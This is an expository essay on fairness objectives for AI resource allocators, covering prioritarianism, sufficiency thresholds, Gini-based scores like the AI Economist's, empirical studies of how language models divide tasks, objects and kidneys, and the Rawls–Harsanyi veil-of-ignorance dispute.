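Parfit's alternative, the priority view, is that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". In his analogy, people high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody else existed. Similarly, a benefit to a badly off person matters more because of how badly off she is, not because others are better off.

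We can write the view as a sum,

$$W=\sum_i f(u_i)$$

where $u_i$ is a person's well-being and $f$ is a curve that keeps rising but gets flatter. The Atkinson family has the same form, with payoffs in place of well-being. If $f$ is the square root, raising somebody from 10 to 20 adds 1.31 to the score whether everyone else is at 5 or at 500. For an egalitarian, the same gift widens a gap if the others are at 5 and narrows one if they are at 500. Levelling down never raises the sum, because every loss lowers it and nothing makes up for the loss.

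The view leaves open how fast the curve should flatten. Parfit suggests that its supporters could prefer 140 for everyone in the divided world, but with an Atkinson parameter of 1, the unequal world ranks slightly higher. With a parameter of 2, the equal world ranks higher. Parfit admits that we can only use our judgement here, as egalitarians must when they weigh equality against benefits.

At the extreme, the worst off get absolute priority, as under maximin. That rule ranks Plan C, which pays (7, 7, 7, 7), equal to a plan that pays (7, 20, 20, 20), because the lowest payoff is the same. An egalitarian might choose Plan C, but on the priority view the extra 39 coins are simply good. Parfit found passages in Rawls that support each choice and one that supports a tie. He concluded that Rawls's main argument, in which people choose principles without knowing their own position, favours the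 larger payoffs, since any of them might turn out to be one of the people who get 20. The usual way to break such ties is leximin, which works by comparing payoffs for the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on.

### One person with two possible futures

Under a view that never compares people, it also makes no difference whether a gain and a loss fall on the same person or on different people. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) raise this objection in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*. In their main example, a person will soon develop one of two conditions, each equally likely. The severe one would leave her unable even to sit up for much of the day, and the mild one would only limit how far she can walk. A stranger must choose a treatment for her before anyone knows which condition she will get. One treatment helps somewhat if the condition is severe, and the other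 cures her if it is mild. She is indifferent between the two treatments.

Suppose the first treatment would raise her from 20 to 30 if the condition is severe, and the second from 80 to 90 if it is mild. Each offers an even chance of gaining ten units. With a square-root curve, the move from 20 to 30 adds 1.00 to the prioritarian score, and the move from 80 to 90 adds only 0.54. By this score, the stranger should choose the first treatment, and should still do so if the second would raise her by 18 units, even though she would then prefer the second. Otsuka and Voorhoeve find this unreasonable. They see nothing wrong with going by her own expected benefit when we consider her without regard to how others are doing.

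They then change the case so that half of a group will certainly develop the severe condition and the other half the mild one, and the stranger can treat only one half. Here they agree that the severe cases should come first. A gain may compensate the person who took a risk to get it, but one person's cure doesn't compensate another person who stays in bed. They think the priority view misses something important because it treats the two situations alike.

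Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, doesn't share the first intuition. He finds it natural to protect somebody from the chance of a bedridden life, even if that lowers her expected benefit somewhat. He also notes that Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite surveys to support their judgement about the group, but none that clearly support their judgement about the single person. If people disagree about that case, it can't do much to refute the priority view.

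Parfit tries to show that the two judgements don't fit together. His example has two strangers, Tom and Ted. One is very badly off and the other very well off, but we don't know which is which. We can raise the badly off one from 10 to 20 or the well-off one from 80 to 91. Otsuka thinks we should help the badly off one. Yet Tom's prospects are the same as if he were the only person involved, with an even chance of being at 10 or at 80. In both cases, we could tell him that the possible rise from 80 to 91 gave him the larger expected benefit. Parfit asks why that answer should be good enough when Tom is alone if it isn't when Ted is there.

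*Reply to Crisp* gives part of Otsuka and Voorhoeve's answer. When nobody knows who will become severely ill, treating the mild condition can be justified to each person, because it gives each of them the best prospects. We can't give this justification to someone who already knows she will get the severe condition. Ignorance does seem to matter morally here, though it makes the contrast between one person and many less sharp than it first appeared. Their objection also applies only when we set aside everyone else. If Tom is at 10 and most people in the world are at 50, an egalitarian has a reason to help him, even if our choice affects only him.

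Ord (2015) goes further in *A new counterexample to prioritarianism*, showing that the priority view can favour an act that increases inequality, lowers total well-being and gives everyone worse prospects. The following simple case is similar, but it lowers the expected total rather than the actual one. Two people will both be at 100 if things go well and both at 10 if they go badly, with even chances. A policy would change these levels to 80 and 85 if things go well, and to 20 and 22 if they go badly. The policy lowers the expected total from 110 to 103.5, lowers each person's expected level and creates inequality where there was none. But it raises the average of the square-root score from 13.2 to 13.7. Ord sees little to recommend such acts. A prioritarian might reply that the policy works like insurance against a very bad outcome, and that this protection has some value even when it lowers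 everyone's expected level.

For someone writing a score, the question is whether the program should average each person's possible outcomes and then apply the curve, or apply the curve to each possible outcome and then average. If it averages first, the single patient's two treatments tie at an expected level of 55, as Otsuka and Voorhoeve would like. But in the case of Tom and Ted, averaging first makes the program help the one who is well off, because this gives both an expected level of 50.5 instead of 50, even though one of them is certain to be left at 10.

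### Enough for everyone

In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), Harry Frankfurt argued, against both egalitarians and economists, that if everyone had enough, it wouldn't matter morally that some had more. He thought poverty troubles us because poor people have too little, and that we confuse this with their having less than others. He also thought a concern with equality could do harm, because it leads people to compare their income with their neighbours' instead of asking what they need for the life they want.

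Frankfurt also gave an example in which equal shares are disastrous. Ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, and there are 40 units. If each gets four, all ten die. If eight get five each, eight live. He used cases like this against the economic argument that equal shares maximize utility because each extra unit does less good than the last. Extra units may do no good at all until a person has enough of them.

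Chung (2016) explains in *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?* that Frankfurt's standard for having enough is reasonable contentment, which does not compare people and may differ from one person to another. Frankfurt meant more than bare subsistence. A person has enough money when she is content, or could reasonably be content, to have no more than she has. This makes some sense as advice about how to live, but it is hard to apply as a rule for dividing resources, because an allocator would have to decide whose discontent was reasonable. Someone with modest ambitions would also need less than someone with grand ones, which brings back the problem of expensive tastes.

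Crisp (2003), in *Equality, priority, and compassion*, argued for a threshold on different grounds. He accepted the levelling-down objection to equality but thought that the priority view had its own problem when everyone involved is well off. If we can give fine wine to either the rich or the even richer, the priority view gives the rich some extra claim to it, which seems absurd. Crisp suggested that our concern for the worse off is compassion, which stops when somebody has enough. He set the threshold at the point where an impartial spectator who feels for everyone affected would stop feeling compassion. Benefits to people below the threshold matter more the worse off those people are, and they take precedence over benefits to people above it, unless the benefits below it are trivial. Nobody above the threshold has special priority.

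In *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007), Paula Casal separated two claims in these views. The positive claim, which almost everyone can accept, is that it is important for people to reach the threshold. The negative claim is that equality and priority no longer matter once they have. Casal mainly criticizes the negative claim. Suppose that everyone has enough and a government taxes the merely comfortable to enrich billionaires, without pushing anyone below the threshold. Many people would call this unfair, but Frankfurt's view gives them no reason to.

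Casal argued that moving the threshold doesn't help. If it is low, the view ignores large inequalities among people only just getting by. If it is high, fewer important inequalities lie above it, but it becomes much less plausible that small benefits to people just below it should take precedence over large benefits to people just above. She concluded that a threshold should supplement other principles, not replace them. This seems the most defensible form of the view, but it means that "enough for everyone" can't be an allocator's whole objective.

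### Counting people or adding up shortfalls

Plans B and C showed that a rule that counts the people who reach the line and a rule that adds up shortfalls can favour different divisions. A smaller example shows how each rule treats the poorest person. Suppose the line is 10 units, and one person has 1 and another has 9. Bringing both up to the line would take ten more units, but the allocator has only one.

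| What the allocator tries to reduce | Before | After giving the unit to the person with 1 | After giving it to the person with 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people below the line | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total shortfall | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Sum of squared shortfalls | 82 | 65 | 81 |

Suppose enough is 10 units, one person has 9 and another has 1, and an allocator has one unit to give. If it maximizes the number of people who have enough, it gives the unit to the person with 9. With no spare unit, it would even take the poorer person's only unit and give it to the other, because one of the two would then have enough. An allocator that minimizes the total shortfall could give the unit to either person, because the total would fall by the same amount. If it had two units, it would not give both to the person with 9, because the second would be wasted. An allocator that minimizes the sum of the squared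 shortfalls gives the unit to the person with 1, because squaring gives the most weight to the largest shortfall. James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke included the squared measure in a family of poverty measures they proposed in 1984.

The right choice depends on whether an extra unit of the resource helps someone who still won't have enough. In Frankfurt's example, four units are too few to keep a person alive, so it makes sense to count survivors. Income is different because a person with two dollars a day can buy more food than a person with one. The number of poor people is the easiest statistic to explain to the public, but judging a programme by it rewards the programme for ignoring the people furthest behind.

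Real poverty lines rarely come from a theory of contentment or compassion. The World Bank bases its line for extreme poverty, which it raised to $3.00 a day in 2025, on the national lines of poor countries. The European Union counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60 percent of their country's median. A relative line like the EU's allows for the higher cost of taking part in a richer society, but it can also reward levelling down. If three people earn 5, 10 and 20, the median is 10 and the line is 6, so one person is poor. If the middle person's income falls to 8, the line drops to 4.8 and nobody counts as poor, although no one's income has risen.

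Any sharp line also makes small measurement errors important. With a line of 10 and absolute priority below it, raising one person from 9.5 to 9.9 comes before raising a thousand people from 10 to 20. Crisp's exception for trivial benefits covers some such cases, but somebody has to decide which benefits are trivial. A designer can soften the problem by giving benefits below the line extra weight instead of absolute priority. This makes the view more like the priority view, but with a sudden drop in weight at the line.

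### The AI Economist's version of equality

The best-known attempt to build equality into an AI system's objective is the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce introduced in 2020 and described in *Science Advances* in 2022. Simulated workers collected wood and stone, and earned coins by trading them or building houses. Some were more skilled than others, so their incomes differed. A planner set the tax rate for each income bracket, and the program shared out the revenue equally. The workers and the planner both learned by reinforcement learning, so the planner had to deal with workers who changed their behaviour when taxes changed. Some workers learned to pay less tax by alternating between high and low incomes.

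In the 2020 version, the planner scored at least 16 percent higher on its combined measure of equality and productivity than a tax formula based on the work of the economist Emmanuel Saez. Compared with no taxes, it raised equality by 47 percent and lowered productivity by 11 percent. In games with human players, a tax schedule adapted from the planner's did about as well as the Saez formula on the combined measure.

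The measure multiplies total coins by an equality index. With $N$ workers who have $x_1,\dots,x_N$ coins and a Gini coefficient of $G$, the score is

$$\Big(1-\frac{N}{N-1}\,G\Big)\sum_i x_i \;=\; \sum_i x_i-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i<j}|x_i-x_j|$$

The fraction $N/(N-1)$ scales up the Gini coefficient so that the index reaches zero when one worker has everything. The right-hand side, which follows from the definition of the Gini coefficient, shows that the planner adds up everybody's coins and subtracts a penalty for every gap between two people. Plan A scores 20.67, the same as its total utility in the earlier example from Fehr and Schmidt's model, where everyone minded being behind as much as they valued their own coins. The formula therefore treats people as though they felt that way, whether or not they do.

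We can also write the score as a weighted sum of payoffs, in which each person's weight depends only on their rank. With four people, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. No weight is negative, so levelling down never raises the score, but it can leave the score unchanged. If the richest person in Plan A loses 14 of her 20 coins and nobody else gains any, the score stays at 20.67.

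This formula compares people in a way that the priority view does not, because its weights depend on rank. Suppose there are three people, so the weights are 2, 1 and 0, and the planner must pay two of them either (4, 4) or (2, 9). If the third person has 10 coins, the unequal payment scores higher, by 13 to 12. If the third person has nothing, the equal payment scores higher, by 4 to 2. A sum of square roots is higher for the unequal payment in both cases, because the third person's coins add the same amount to each option.

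That doesn't settle which moral view the formula expresses. *Relative priority* (Buchak, 2022) defends a position between the two, on which the good of people who are worse off than others counts for more because of their relative position, but inequality isn't bad in itself. The AI Economist's score fits this view as well as it fits egalitarianism, though Buchak is concerned with well-being and the score was based on coins. Zheng and colleagues also tried objectives based on the workers' utility, which included the burden of labour.

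The formula sets how much equality can be given up for a given gain in prosperity. For a large population in Parfit's three outcomes, it gives an average score of 100 when everyone is at 100, 125 when half are at 200 and half are still at 100, and 102.5 when half are at 200 and half have fallen to 70. It therefore ranks the last outcome slightly above the first, a ranking that Parfit's moderate egalitarians may reject. The simulation could not show that either judgement is mistaken.

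### Why the Gini coefficient is a poor target

A planner that maximizes total income times equality is at least rewarded for raising total income, unlike an allocator that tries only to lower the Gini coefficient. The next table compares Plan A with four other sets of payoffs. Higher numbers are better in the columns for total times equality and the sum of square roots, and lower numbers are better in the other two.

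| Payoffs | Gini coefficient | Total times equality | Sum of square roots | Squared shortfalls below 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 6, 5, 5 (Plan A) | 0.32 | 20.7 | 11.4 | 2 |
| 6, 6, 5, 5 | 0.05 | 20.7 | 9.4 | 2 |
| 2, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.32 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 106 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 144 |
| 30, 7, 6, 6 | 0.37 | 24.7 | 13.0 | 0 |

Of these economies, the one in which everybody has nothing has the best Gini coefficient. (Strictly, the coefficient is undefined there because its formula divides by zero, but programmers often add a tiny number to the denominator to prevent an error, which gives a perfect 0.) Cutting every payoff by 90 percent doesn't change the coefficient, and the last row scores worse than Plan A even though everyone in it is better off.

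An allocator could reach such a result simply by taxing all income at 100 percent and sharing the revenue equally, because people would stop working. The common-pool games that collapsed under equal payouts reached a similar result by accident.

The Gini coefficient also doesn't show where in the distribution the inequality lies. Payoffs of (1, 13, 13, 13) and (7, 7, 7, 19) both total 40 and have a Gini coefficient of 0.225, although the first group includes a destitute person and the second a rich one. The AI Economist's formula, which multiplies equality by the total, gives both groups 28. The sum of square roots distinguishes them, as does any poverty line between 1 and 7.

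Inequality also depends on the period over which it is measured. If two people take turns earning 10 coins and nothing, the Gini coefficient is 0.5 every year, but over two years they have earned the same. Parfit raises a similar question about the priority view, whether "worse off" means worse off now or over a whole life. An allocator that measures each year separately would keep compensating people for bad years that good years had already made up for, while one that measures only lifetimes might refuse help to someone who is hungry today because she used to be rich.

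The alternatives have their own problems as training targets. A count of people above a line changes only when somebody crosses it, so an allocator that learns from small improvements gets no signal when a person rises from 1 to 9 if the line is 10. Under maximin, it learns only from the payoff of whoever is worst off at the time. Squared shortfalls give a signal only below the line, so a designer who uses them must add a term for payoffs above it, as Casal's criticism would suggest. A designer can also treat the minimum as a constraint and maximize something else, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do with their floors.

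Research since the AI Economist has made the simulated economies larger and more realistic. TaxAI, which Qirui Mi and colleagues released in 2023, can simulate a government and 10,000 households and uses real data to set up the economy. Its users can have the government pursue economic growth, lower inequality, social welfare or a combination of them. In the *LLM Economist* (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues had language models play workers whose incomes and backgrounds matched US census statistics, and a language model proposed the taxes. In populations of up to 100, the model's tax schedules produced more total welfare than the Saez formula did, and letting the simulated people vote periodically on who should set taxes raised welfare further.

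## What do language models aim at when they divide resources?

The allocators described so far had aims that their designers wrote down, but people who ask a chatbot to share out shifts or rank grant applications usually don't specify a formula. Researchers can only infer a language model's aim from its behaviour. They can ask it which divisions are fair, give it a single case to decide, or let it allocate for many rounds. The results for the same model can differ between these tests, and small changes to a prompt can also alter them.

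### Handing out work for a hundred rounds

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models released between March and September 2025. Each model played the mayor of a small town and assigned maths problems and research questions to 12 members. Members earned a commission for every task they received, whether or not they solved it. If a member failed, the mayor could give the task to another member. Each game had 50 tasks and lasted about 100 rounds. The researchers built 63 games in which the same members tended to do well throughout, so the mayor had to choose between relying on the best members and sharing the work.

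The instructions told the model to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", but not how much weight to give each. After every assignment, the model saw the members' records, the return so far and the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each member had received. The researchers' score was

$$(1-\text{Gini})\times\frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{computing cost}}$$

If a mayor shares the work equally among $k$ of the 12 members and gives the others nothing, the first factor equals $k/12$.

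| Allocator | 1 − Gini | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule seeking only equal shares | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule seeking only return | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025), highest-scoring model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (May 2025), model with the highest return | 0.45 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| Random assignment | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 0.62 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
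| GPT-5 High (August 2025), lowest-scoring model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

(The scores differ a little from the product of the two columns, probably because the researchers averaged over games.)

No model scored as well as either of the one-sided rules at the top, and random assignment beat 15 of the 20. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian leaning and accept severe inequality for the sake of output. Every model did spread the work less evenly than random assignment. But if the models were sacrificing equality for output, they gained little. Even Hunyuan-TurboS achieved only 40 percent of the return-seeking rule's improvement over random assignment. Grok 4 did worse than the equal-shares rule on both equality and return, so a preference for return can't explain its choices.

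A better explanation is that many models relied too much on the members' test scores. Before the first round, the mayor saw how each member had done on standard tests but not what each one cost to run, so a member with high scores could still give a poor return. Grok 4's assignments correlated at 0.88 with the members' starting scores but only 0.26 with the returns they later produced. For DeepSeek-V3, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.76.

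Prompts shifted the models' choices. In tests with ten of the models, promising a reward for equal division or threatening a penalty for inequality raised the equality factor by 0.08 on average, about as much as adding one more member. The return fell by 7 points with the promise and 6 with the threat. Appeals to fairness as a norm or a value had less than half as much effect on equality. The highest score under any of these prompts was 34.7, below the equal-shares rule's score.

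Shi and colleagues also report that models became more utilitarian when their reasoning had to be short. With reasoning limited to one sentence, inequality rose in most of the nine models tested, but the return rose in five and fell in four. Hunyuan-TurboS's allocations became much less equal and its return dropped from 69 to 47, which looks more like worse allocation than a change of aim.

### What the score rewards

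An allocator can score well despite dividing work very unequally, even though the researchers multiplied equality by return to prevent "maximizing one objective at the complete expense of the other". The return-seeking rule outscored every model while dividing work about as unequally as a mayor who used only three of the 12 members. Because the score is a product, doubling return makes up for halving equality, so a high enough return can offset almost any inequality.

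The score resembles the AI Economist's, which multiplies total coins by equality, but the AI Economist's coins belong to the workers, so both factors describe how the same people fare. In the mayor's town, equality is measured over commissions, while the return consists of correct answers that no member receives. The score isn't a social welfare function in the usual sense, because it doesn't combine the members' payoffs.

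It is also misleading to call a high return "utilitarian". An allocator that seeks correct answers at low cost behaves more like an employer. A utilitarian who cared about the members would add up their commissions, and that total is larger when members fail, because each retry pays someone else.

The members were language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The prompt described them as members of a town, but it listed their results on tests such as MMLU, and its notes on the tests referred to "the model's ability". Sending most questions to the best program is ordinary engineering and deprives no one of wages, so the benchmark is weak evidence of how language models would divide work among people.

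### Dividing objects that people value differently

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compares how language models and humans divide resources among people. It uses ten problems from a questionnaire study by Herreiner and Puppe (2007), each with three to six indivisible objects and in some cases money. Hosseini and Khanna gave each problem 100 times to each of four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The main prompts asked for the fairest division.

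An example from the study, with names and objects added here, shows how principles of fairness conflict when tastes differ. Ann values a clock at 45, a lamp at 20 and a radio at 35. Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25. The allocator may leave an object unassigned.

| Ann gets | Ben gets | Value to Ann | Value to Ben | Principle satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Clock | 35 | 35 | Equal value |
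| Clock | Lamp | 45 | 40 | No envy |
| Clock | Lamp and radio | 45 | 65 | Maximin |
| Clock and radio | Lamp | 80 | 40 | Highest total |

A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have another person's share. The maximin division is not envy-free because Ann values the lamp and radio together at 55, more than her clock. In this example, the only way to prevent envy is to throw something away.

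People often chose the division that made the value each person received most equal. The models rarely chose that division unless it was also envy-free. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to give envy-free answers more often than people did (51.1 percent of the time, compared with 43.8 percent). This may be a side effect of a shortcut rather than a principled objection to envy. Claude tended to give each person the single object they valued most and, if necessary, discard the rest, which often prevents envy.

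GPT-4o and Claude also behaved differently when they could pick from a list of finished divisions, consistently choosing the equal one. Recognizing an equal division on a list is easier than finding one, which requires searching through many combinations. So the divisions these models produced may reflect their ability to search as much as what they treated as fair.

When the prompt didn't ask for fairness, the models mostly maximized total value. This is the closest the study comes to showing a default aim, and it suggests that a user who wants an equal division should ask for one. But asking may not be enough, because models told to play someone who cares about a particular kind of fairness did not reliably divide resources that way, and only GPT-4o made much use of money to even out unequal shares.

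A model might also represent one of the recipients. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked models the questions that 150 people had answered about whether their own share of ten objects was acceptable. Agreement with the matching person's answers ranged from 55 percent for DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) to 67 percent for Phi-4, a small model from December 2024. Agreement was 61 percent for GPT-5.6-Terra, released in 2026, so newer and more capable models were not closer to people's answers.

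The models were stricter than people about what counted as an acceptable share. They also almost never agreed to a swap that would leave them worse off and somebody else better off, which people sometimes did. That could be a good trait in a model negotiating for a client, who may not want it to be generous with her property, but it would be a bad one in a model standing in for people in a survey of what they consider fair.

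### Which patient gets the kidney?

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models from 2024 and 2025 with people who had answered the same questions in earlier studies. In the first experiment, the patients in each pair needed the same kidney but differed in age, daily drinks or number of dependants. Each model was given all 14 pairs 60 times.

Models usually agreed with most people when patients differed only in age or only in drinking, and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They disagreed with most people about dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) tended to choose the patient with fewer people to support, while most people chose the one with more.

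A second experiment tested how the models weighed attributes against each other. It combined two ages, two drinking habits and two states of health into eight patients and compared every pair. The 289 human participants generally put age first but made exceptions, such as when the younger patient drank heavily and had also had cancer. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. Hosseini says in *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State news article (Fetzer, 2026), that models "fixate on a single factor" while people balance several.

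These orderings are not reliable evidence of settled values, because some models' answers changed with how the questions were presented. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking ahead of age when they could see their earlier answers, and reversed that order when they couldn't. In the first experiment, describing the second patient before the first changed Claude's preferred patient in 36 percent of the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) did not change its preference in any of them.

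The models also showed much less disagreement than people did. Across the 14 pairs, 17.3 percent of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 percent of model answers, depending on the model. The models seldom chose to flip a coin when they had the option.

Part of this difference comes from comparing one model with many people. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' kidney data, 6.9 percent of answers changed when a question was repeated. We would expect this if people gave their less usual answer about 3.6 percent of the time, which is within the models' range, so a model is about as decisive as one person. Dickerson and colleagues reply that the comparison with a population is still the relevant one, because many users may consult the same model. If every hospital used the same model, a patient it ranked low would lose out everywhere, whereas doctors who disagreed with one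 another might give her a chance somewhere.

Training on 3,960 examples of human decisions raised the share of people's choices that Qwen3-14B (2025) predicted correctly from 58 to 77 percent. But a decision tree, a series of simple questions about the patients, reached 78 percent with the same data and is much easier to inspect. The retrained models also flipped coins in the wrong cases, with more than 60 percent of their flips coming where people had made a choice.

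### Blame without a penalty

Models released in 2026 readily choose to flip a coin in a slightly different case. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), two patients again needed one kidney. They had the same prospects and differed only in that one used to smoke, drink heavily or use drugs but had stopped. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 from April 2026 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from February. They ran seven both with and without extended reasoning.

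People gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit in 67.6 percent of cases, while the models decided at random in 82.6 percent. In a related set of scenarios, the models held patients about as responsible for their own behaviour as people did, rating their responsibility at 4.43 out of 5 compared with the human average of 4.42. But the models considered it more unfair to allocate the kidney on that basis, with an average rating of 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9 for people.

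The models' choices therefore matched the principle they stated. A person can consistently hold smokers responsible for smoking and still think that losing out on a kidney is the wrong penalty. Comparing the models with the people can't settle which were right, because that is a moral question.

Some models differed from the average. Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) nearly always chose the patient without the habit, while GPT-5.4 mini (March 2026) chose the one with the habit about a fifth of the time. The share of random decisions fell from 83 to 64 percent when the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation.

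Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier kidney study to the information in the scenarios. A heavy drinker in that study might have had worse medical prospects, which gave a model a reason to prefer the other patient. The new scenarios removed that reason and left blame as the only one. This explanation is plausible, but only one model, Llama 3.3 70B, appears in both studies, so some of the difference could also come from changes between generations of models.

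A model's answers about one kidney also don't show what it would do if it ran a waiting list for a year. There is still little evidence of how newer models behave over long periods. *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026), published in November, simulated a manager who repeatedly divided capital between two traders and wrote reviews of their work. The inequality between the traders' shares varied with the pressure conditions the researchers set, but the reviews rarely contained openly pressuring phrases. The simulation used one model and 12 sets of runs, and much of the effect came from one condition. Still, the result gives auditors a reason to check how much each person received as well as what the model wrote to them.

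## How could the aim be chosen legitimately?

When a chatbot draws up a rota for a hospital ward, its aim comes from its training and the manager's prompt, neither of which the nurses chose. The nurses could vote on every rota, or vote once on a principle, such as "share night shifts equally", and leave the chatbot to apply it. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, favour principles partly because people can understand and debate them more easily than a dataset of separate choices.

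### Voting on a principle

Suppose the four people who face Plans A (20, 6, 5, 5), B (3, 9, 9, 9) and C (7, 7, 7, 7) vote on principles instead of plans. "Highest total" leads to Plan A, maximin leads to Plan C, and "highest total, provided the gap between richest and poorest is at most 6 coins" leads to Plan B. If the four know which person they are, they can work out how many coins each principle would give them, and the third principle wins by three votes to one, as Plan B did. Players in the Democratic AI experiments also voted on general rules, called mechanisms, while knowing who had the large endowment, and their votes on the libertarian rule split by wealth.

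A principle can't name people, which prevents some abuses, such as a majority voting to take Ann's coins and give them to Ben. But a majority can often find a general description, like "tenants", that fits the people it wants to take from. Arrow's theorem applies to rankings of principles as well as to rankings of divisions.

People vote differently if the principle will govern many divisions and their positions keep changing. If chance reassigned the four positions every month, each person could expect an average of 9 coins a month from Plan A, 7.5 from B and 7 from C. All four would then have a reason to vote for the highest total, including those who would do badly this month. In practice, people's positions seldom change this much. A patient with a chronic illness, for example, knows she will be in much the same position next year.

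### Choosing without knowing who you are

The veil of ignorance removes this knowledge. People behind it choose a principle without knowing which position in the resulting division will be theirs. Harsanyi used the idea in 1953, and John Rawls gave it its name and its best-known form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls's imagined parties know general facts about psychology and economics but nothing about their own talents, social position or idea of a good life. Nobody can tailor a principle to her own advantage. Since nothing distinguishes the parties from one another, they all reason alike, so there are no minorities to outvote or conflicting rankings to combine.

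Rawls and Harsanyi agreed on this much and still disagreed about what the parties would choose.

| Plan | Average payoff | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 |
| B | 7.5 | 3 |
| C | 7 | 7 |

Harsanyi thought that a person who doesn't know her position should treat every position as equally likely and choose the option with the highest expected utility. If utility is the number of coins, she chooses Plan A. Rawls thought that such people would have no basis for assigning probabilities and would protect themselves against the worst position. They would therefore follow maximin and choose the plan whose worst position is best, which is Plan C. Plan B, which won the open vote, is worse than Plan A by both standards.

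Harsanyi's argument supports maximising average *utility*, which may not mean maximising coins. If each extra coin matters less to the chooser than the last, her calculation is the same as that of an allocator using the Atkinson formula, with her caution about risk in place of its inequality aversion. If she is cautious enough, Plan C again scores higher than Plan A. So someone who accepts equal probabilities might still choose Rawls's plan.

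### Are equal probabilities justified?

We can test how much the disputed premise matters by changing the chance of turning out to be Person 1, who gets 20 coins under Plan A and 3 under Plan B. The table shows the expected number of coins when the other three positions share the remaining probability equally.

| Chance of being Person 1 | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1 | 8.7 | 7 |
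| 25% | 9.0 | 7.5 | 7 |
| 50% | 12.7 | 6.0 | 7 |

Plan B is best if this chance is below about 18 percent, and Plan A is best if it is higher. No probabilities would make Plan C the best choice for somebody who wants as many coins as possible. B pays more than C on average unless the chance of being Person 1 is at least a third, and in that case A pays at least 10 on average. Somebody would choose Plan C only if they cared especially about low payoffs or refused to use probabilities.

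The usual argument for equal probabilities is that somebody with no evidence has no reason to think any position more likely than another. But the probabilities then depend on how she lists the possibilities, and without evidence she has no reason to prefer one list to another. Her chance of being Person 1 is 25 percent if she counts four people, but 50 percent if she counts two classes, "Person 1" and "everyone else", which moves Plan C ahead of Plan B.

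There is a good *moral* reason to count people, because doing so gives everyone's interests the same weight. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two men disagreed about moral ideals rather than technical points of decision theory. Harsanyi's equal chances express an ideal of impersonality, in which the chooser adds up everyone's utility. Rawls's ban on probabilities is meant to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality. This diagnosis is convincing, but it weakens both arguments, because if each version of the veil already contains its author's moral view, neither can do much to persuade someone who doesn't share that view.

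Buchak takes an intermediate position, in which the chooser assumes an equal chance of being in each position but gives extra weight to the worse outcomes. Suppose she gives the worst position half the weight, the second worst a third, the third worst a sixth and the best none. Plan A is then worth 5.2 coins to her, B 6 and C 7, so she picks C even though she doesn't consider only the worst position. *Avoiding Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* objects that Buchak still relies on a version of Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances, which it argues is untenable.

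### Is maximin a reasonable way to choose?

*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) criticizes the decision rule itself. In its example, someone in New York is offered a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago, but she would have to fly to Chicago to take it. The worst possible result of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires her to stay in New York, however safe the flight is. Harsanyi thought it irrational to let a very unlikely event determine the whole decision.

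Harsanyi also rejected maximin as a rule for dividing things. In his example, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under maximin, the second patient gets the drug because he is worse off. Harsanyi would give it to the first, which he called common sense. Rawls thought that passing someone over because others would benefit more treats them merely as a means. Harsanyi replied that refusing someone a drug he doesn't own is not *using* him, and that if it were, refusing the first patient would be at least as bad.

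In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls said maximin makes sense for a particular kind of risky choice, in which the chooser has little basis for probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and would find the worst results of the alternatives hard to accept. Whether Plan C meets the last two conditions depends on what the coins buy. It would be reckless to risk ending up with five coins if a person needs seven to eat, but if five are already plenty, giving up a chance of 20 to be sure of seven looks timid. Harsanyi replied that maximin leads to sensible choices only when maximizing expected utility would lead to much the same ones.

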